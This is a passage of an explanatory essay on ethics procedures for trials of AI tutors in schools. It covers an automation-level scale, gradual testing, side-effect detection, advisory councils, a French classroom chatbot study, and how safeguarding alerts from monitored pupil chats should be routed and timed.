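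Researchers in a school trial know which pupils are in each class and can ask their families for consent, so Dekker and colleagues keep the usual checks on informed consent. But parents still can't be fully informed, because some side effects may only be discovered during the trial. The letter home should therefore describe the known risks and ask parents to agree to a process for finding and handling unexpected effects.

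### How much the teacher hands over

Dekker and colleagues sort AI systems by how much control the teacher gives up. Treating all school AI alike would either burden harmless studies with paperwork or let risky ones through too easily. The scale comes from Inge Molenaar, who adapted it from one for self-driving cars in an OECD chapter on personalised learning (2021). Molenaar numbers the levels from 0 to 5 and Dekker and colleagues number them from 1 to 6, so a board should check which version a research team is using. The table uses the 1-to-6 numbering.

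| Level | What the technology does | What the teacher does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organises nothing | Controls everything | An ordinary lesson |
| 2 | Supplies materials and information | Controls and monitors everything | A dashboard of pupils' progress |
| 3 | Takes over specific tasks | Controls most tasks and monitors the technology at all times | Snappet, which picks problems for each pupil |
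| 4 | Takes over more tasks and calls for help when needed | Monitors, and steps in when alerted | Cognitive Tutor, which picks problems and comments on each step |
| 5 | Runs the learning within one subject area | Steps in only in exceptional cases | MathSpring, which also guides pupils' choice of goals |
| 6 | Runs the learning across subjects | Has no role | Some products for learning outside school |

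Schools are not meant to work their way up the scale. Molenaar thinks full automation may never suit education, whose aims go well beyond tutoring pupils in a subject. Dekker and colleagues consider level 4 the most important threshold, because from that level on the teacher hands some of the oversight to the software.

### The four procedures

#### Gradual testing

Researchers first ask the people concerned what the technology should achieve. They then test a prototype in a small, controlled setting (stage I), run a field experiment (stage II) and repeat it with a representative sample (stage III). Drug testing inspired the sequence, with prototype trials replacing laboratory tests.

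Each stage exposes more children but can also reveal rarer harms. If 20 pupils try a prototype and none is harmed, the risk could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 85 pupils without an incident, the upper limit is about 3.5 per cent, and after 2,000 it is about 0.15 per cent. These figures assume that the researchers would notice every harm, and that harm to one pupil does not make harm to another more likely. A prototype trial without incidents therefore justifies a field experiment, but it is little evidence that a national launch would be safe.

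#### Detecting risks and side effects

Every study at level 2 or above needs a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and a way to detect side effects. Some side effects show up only later or in a different setting. For example, pupils may do well with an AI tutor but badly without it, and a team that tests them only on the tutor's platform would miss this.

Researchers also need to hear about individual incidents. If pupils use the AI when no researcher is present, the app needs a visible way for them to report problems. From level 4, researchers must also actively ask about problems, with additional consent, because they are taking over oversight that the teacher has given up.

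#### Stating why it should work

Researchers must explain in advance how they expect the AI to produce its effect, and preregister that explanation along with their responsibilities and stopping rules. Dekker and colleagues call this procedure "explainability and severity". A severe test is one that a wrong theory would probably fail. The working paper on the Turkish trial describes no stopping rule.

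Suppose a team believes that an algebra tutor helps because pupils must attempt a step before they get a hint. The team could test this by giving randomly chosen classes a version without that requirement. If both versions raise unaided test scores equally, the tutor works but the theory is wrong, and the team has less reason to expect the same result in other schools.

Dekker and colleagues argue that AI in education is not reliable unless someone can explain why it works. This seems too strict, since doctors used aspirin successfully for decades before anyone understood how it worked. But a proposed explanation is useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because a board can use it to decide what to monitor. For example, if hints are supposed to make pupils think, somebody should check whether pupils are thinking or just clicking until the answer appears.

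#### Democratic oversight

The last procedure adds an advisory council to the ethics board. The council includes at least one member of each group taking part, such as a pupil and a teacher, and can influence how the study runs or whether it stops. In a study with children, the council should also include a parent.

Ethics boards could refer riskier studies to a public committee. The model comes from American biosafety, where local committees can refer high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. AI in education doesn't have such a body yet. Dekker and colleagues suggest that boards could use existing risk categories, such as those in the EU AI Act, to decide which studies to refer.

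| Procedure | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual testing | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Incidents | Easy reporting | Easy reporting | Active detection, with additional consent | Active detection, with additional consent |
| Preregistered mechanism | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Public committee | Not needed | Board or council may refer the study | Board or council may refer the study | Board must refer the study |

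### One tutor in two places

Suppose the tutor in the invented algebra trial chats with pupils and chooses their next problem, while the teacher watches a dashboard that shows each pupil's progress and flags anyone who is stuck. This puts the tutor at level 4.

In stage I, about a dozen pupils would try the tutor with a researcher beside them. Stage II would be the trial in six classes, and stage III would need many schools of different kinds. Once a week, the team would ask every pupil whether the tutor had said anything wrong, confusing or upsetting. The team would explain these questions beforehand in the consent letter. The preregistration would specify who can halt the trial and which results would make them do so. A small council of pupils, a teacher and a parent would see the plans before the first lesson and hear about any incidents.

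If the teacher chose the problems and only the feedback came from the tutor, the tutor would drop to level 3. Gradual testing would then be a recommendation, and a button for reporting issues would be enough. A company could move the tutor between levels with a software update, so a board should classify it by the most it could do during the trial.

The dashboard may also provide less oversight than the level suggests. With 28 pupils in a 50-minute lesson, the teacher has less than two minutes to monitor each pupil, even without helping anyone. A row of green ticks shows that a pupil is solving equations, but not that the pupil has just told the tutor about a parent's drinking. The scale measures who organises the learning, not how freely the AI talks, so a level 3 tutor that chats about anything may be riskier than a level 5 program that only sets equations. Dekker and colleagues accept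 that the scale is crude, but argue that it draws the most important distinction for deciding who is responsible.

If pupils use the same tutor at home in the evening, nobody watches the dashboard and the tutor runs the whole session. Because it covers only algebra, it is at level 5 under Molenaar's definition, where referral to a public committee is optional. But Dekker and colleagues require referral at level 6 because no teacher oversees the AI any more, and that reason applies equally to a pupil using the tutor alone at home.

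Sending every maths homework app to a national committee would be excessive. But for a tutor that holds open conversations, the lack of oversight seems a better guide to the level than the number of subjects covered, so the board should treat home use as level 6. Until a public committee exists, the board could at least bring in a child protection specialist and ask parents outside the study to comment on the plan.

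The team should also run another small trial before allowing home use. At home, a pupil might use the tutor at midnight, ask it about something other than algebra or lend the account to a younger sister, and good results in class do not show what would happen then. Parents cannot simply replace the teacher, because they may be at work or asleep, and in a few cases a parent will be the reason the child needs help.

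### What 21 board members thought

Dekker and colleagues published their procedures without testing them on anyone. *Usable procedures for responsible experiments with artificial intelligence in education* (2026) reports a first test, in which 21 members of Dutch ethics boards gave feedback over two rounds. By then the four areas were gradual scaling, monitoring of side effects, proportional stopping rules and consultation of the people affected. The last two sound more modest than the earlier requirements for a theory of how the AI works and democratic approval.

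The board members strongly agreed that AI experiments need procedures beyond the standard protections for human subjects. After the first round, the researchers clarified the terminology and the description of the process. They also distinguished general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot, from AI made for education. In the second round, all the members agreed that the procedures were clear and useful.

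The board members disagreed with automatic referral to specialist committees and thought that regular boards could handle most cases. Using regular boards has practical advantages, since a national committee does not yet exist and would probably be slow. Some regular boards have also begun to ask suitable questions. UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* lists inappropriate reliance, distress, emergency responses and model updates among the concerns boards may raise about AI. But the members were judging the competence of boards like their own, and the Ada Lovelace Institute was much less confident about academic and corporate committees in general.

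The unanimous second round is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had revised the procedures to suit the people who then approved them. Those people were board members rather than pupils, parents or teachers. A board can understand a procedure and still approve a harmful study. To test whether the procedures prevent harm, researchers could give several boards the same study plans, some with known flaws, and let only half of the boards use the procedures. One plan could describe a chatbot that gives full answers, like GPT Base in Turkey. If the boards with the procedures caught more flaws without rejecting more sound plans, that would be a reason to require the procedures.

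A busy board may treat clear procedures as a checklist. Van de Poel wrote that his conditions were "not intended as a checklist" and that there can be good moral reasons to override them. A table of requirements by level is easier to use than sixteen principles, but it also makes it easier for a board to stop thinking once it has filled in every box.

### A study without transcripts

Under Van de Poel's condition on monitoring, experimenters should watch for risks while respecting privacy. With a chatbot, these aims conflict because the conversations are both the best evidence of what went wrong and the most private data in the study.

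Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) prioritised privacy in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a study of pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French middle school. Some classes attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, and two days later all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the control group. They also scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). Which classes got the workshop depended on the school timetable, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

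The researchers obtained parents' consent and pupils' assent. They did not collect or look at the chats. Pupils had two browser tabs open, one for the chatbot and one for a questionnaire, where they recorded whether they had used the suggested prompt, whether they trusted the reply and whether they had asked a follow-up question. The pupils did not use personal accounts, and the researchers told them not to type personal information.

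Because of this, Clerc and colleagues could count pupils' follow-up questions but not examine their content. They also collected no demographic details beyond school grade, so they could not check whether the workshop helped some groups more than others. And they would not have known if the chatbot had told a pupil something alarming, unless the pupil or someone else in the room mentioned it.

Pupils used public chatbots, mostly one running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and some switched to others when it failed. The researchers did not collect the transcripts, which kept the conversations private from them but not from the companies that ran the chatbots.

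For one 90-minute session of science problems in class, this was a reasonable choice. It would be a poor one for a tutor that pupils use alone at home for ten weeks. Between reading nothing and reading everything, a team has several options:

- It can ask pupils about problems after each session, which needs no transcripts. This may be enough to meet the requirement for active detection from level 4.
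- It can count things without showing the words. The UK government's product safety standards for England, *Generative AI* (updated in January 2026), expect products to report how long each pupil uses them and how personal the exchanges become, without revealing the content. They should also report how often pupils ask the AI to do their thinking for them.
- Software can scan the chats and show an adult only the passages that suggest danger.
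- A researcher can read a random sample with the names removed, to check what the tutor is teaching.

Asking pupils is the least intrusive option, but pupils miss some harms. The pupils who used GPT Base did not realise that they had learned less, and a child who confides in a tutor about violence at home may not report it as a "problem" in a weekly survey. For classroom use, the algebra team would probably need counts, danger alerts and a small sample of chats. For home use, it should at least have the alerts.

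A parent may agree to the trial but refuse the monitoring. In class, the child could still use the tutor if an adult stays close enough to see the screen. At home, monitoring takes the place of adult supervision, so a family that refuses it should not get home access. Families should still be able to refuse to have the chats analysed for research, because the child's safety does not depend on that analysis.

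### Who reads the logs, and how fast

A plan stating that "the team will monitor the logs" doesn't specify whether anybody will read them on a given day. Boston Children's Hospital's *Requirements for Mental Health Safety Plans in Research Protocols* (2025) is a better model, although it concerns mental health assessments. Researchers must specify which team member will promptly review participants' responses and which scores or answers will trigger action.

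In a school trial, danger alerts should go first to the staff member responsible for child protection, whom English schools call the designated safeguarding lead. This person knows the local services and may already know the family. A named researcher with suitable training should be the backup. In the study of AI impostors, Schumacher and colleagues had every researcher at the summer camp complete the university's youth protection course. The company needs to learn about faulty replies but does not need the pupil's name.

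Under the English standards, a product should collect the safeguarding lead's contact details before a school can activate it. It should then send high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale", which the school and the supplier must settle. During a lesson, an alert should reach an adult in the building within minutes. Someone can review less urgent alerts by the end of the school day, and a weekly check of the random sample is probably enough to catch problems with the teaching.

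Home use needs a different timetable for monitoring. If a pupil writes something worrying at 11 pm on Friday and the safeguarding lead reads it at 8 am on Monday, 57 hours have passed. The team must either pay for someone to be on call or switch the tutor off when nobody is. According to Schools Week, the standards also call for products to detect spikes in night-time use, but the standards are non-statutory. An ethics board can make them binding for a particular trial by including them in its conditions for approval.

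A team that expands its testing also needs more staff to handle the alerts. The classroom trial would produce about 1,700 conversations. Suppose five of them contain a real sign of danger, and the software catches four of these but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The safeguarding lead would get about 38 alerts in ten weeks, four of them real. One person could manage this, since it is roughly four alerts a week. With 20 times as many pupils, there would be about 76 alerts a week, and the software would miss 20 real cases over the trial.

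When a pupil discloses danger, the tutor should tell the pupil how to get help from a person, but that is not enough. WCG, a commercial ethics review company, discussed a therapy chatbot that only offered options to a suicidal participant. WCG concluded that relying on the chatbot alone leaves the participant responsible for seeking help. It suggested notifying the study team in real time so that someone could assess the situation and follow up.

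Under the plan for the algebra tutor, an alert could give the safeguarding lead the pupil's name and the relevant passage. The lead would talk to the pupil, and call the emergency services if the danger is immediate. The lead would also decide whether to contact the parents, which the software should never do automatically, because a parent may be the person the child is afraid of. The researchers would not question the child themselves. They would record that an incident happened, check whether the tutor's reply made things worse and inform the ethics board, which would decide whether the trial can continue.

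Pupils should know that their chats are monitored before they type anything. The English standards cite the data regulator's code for children's services, under which children should be clearly told if someone is monitoring them. The team could write, "A computer checks your chats. If you or someone else seems to be in danger, Ms Khan will read that part and come to talk to you." Some pupils will then keep quiet about things they might otherwise have told the tutor, while others may write to it because they want Ms Khan to know.
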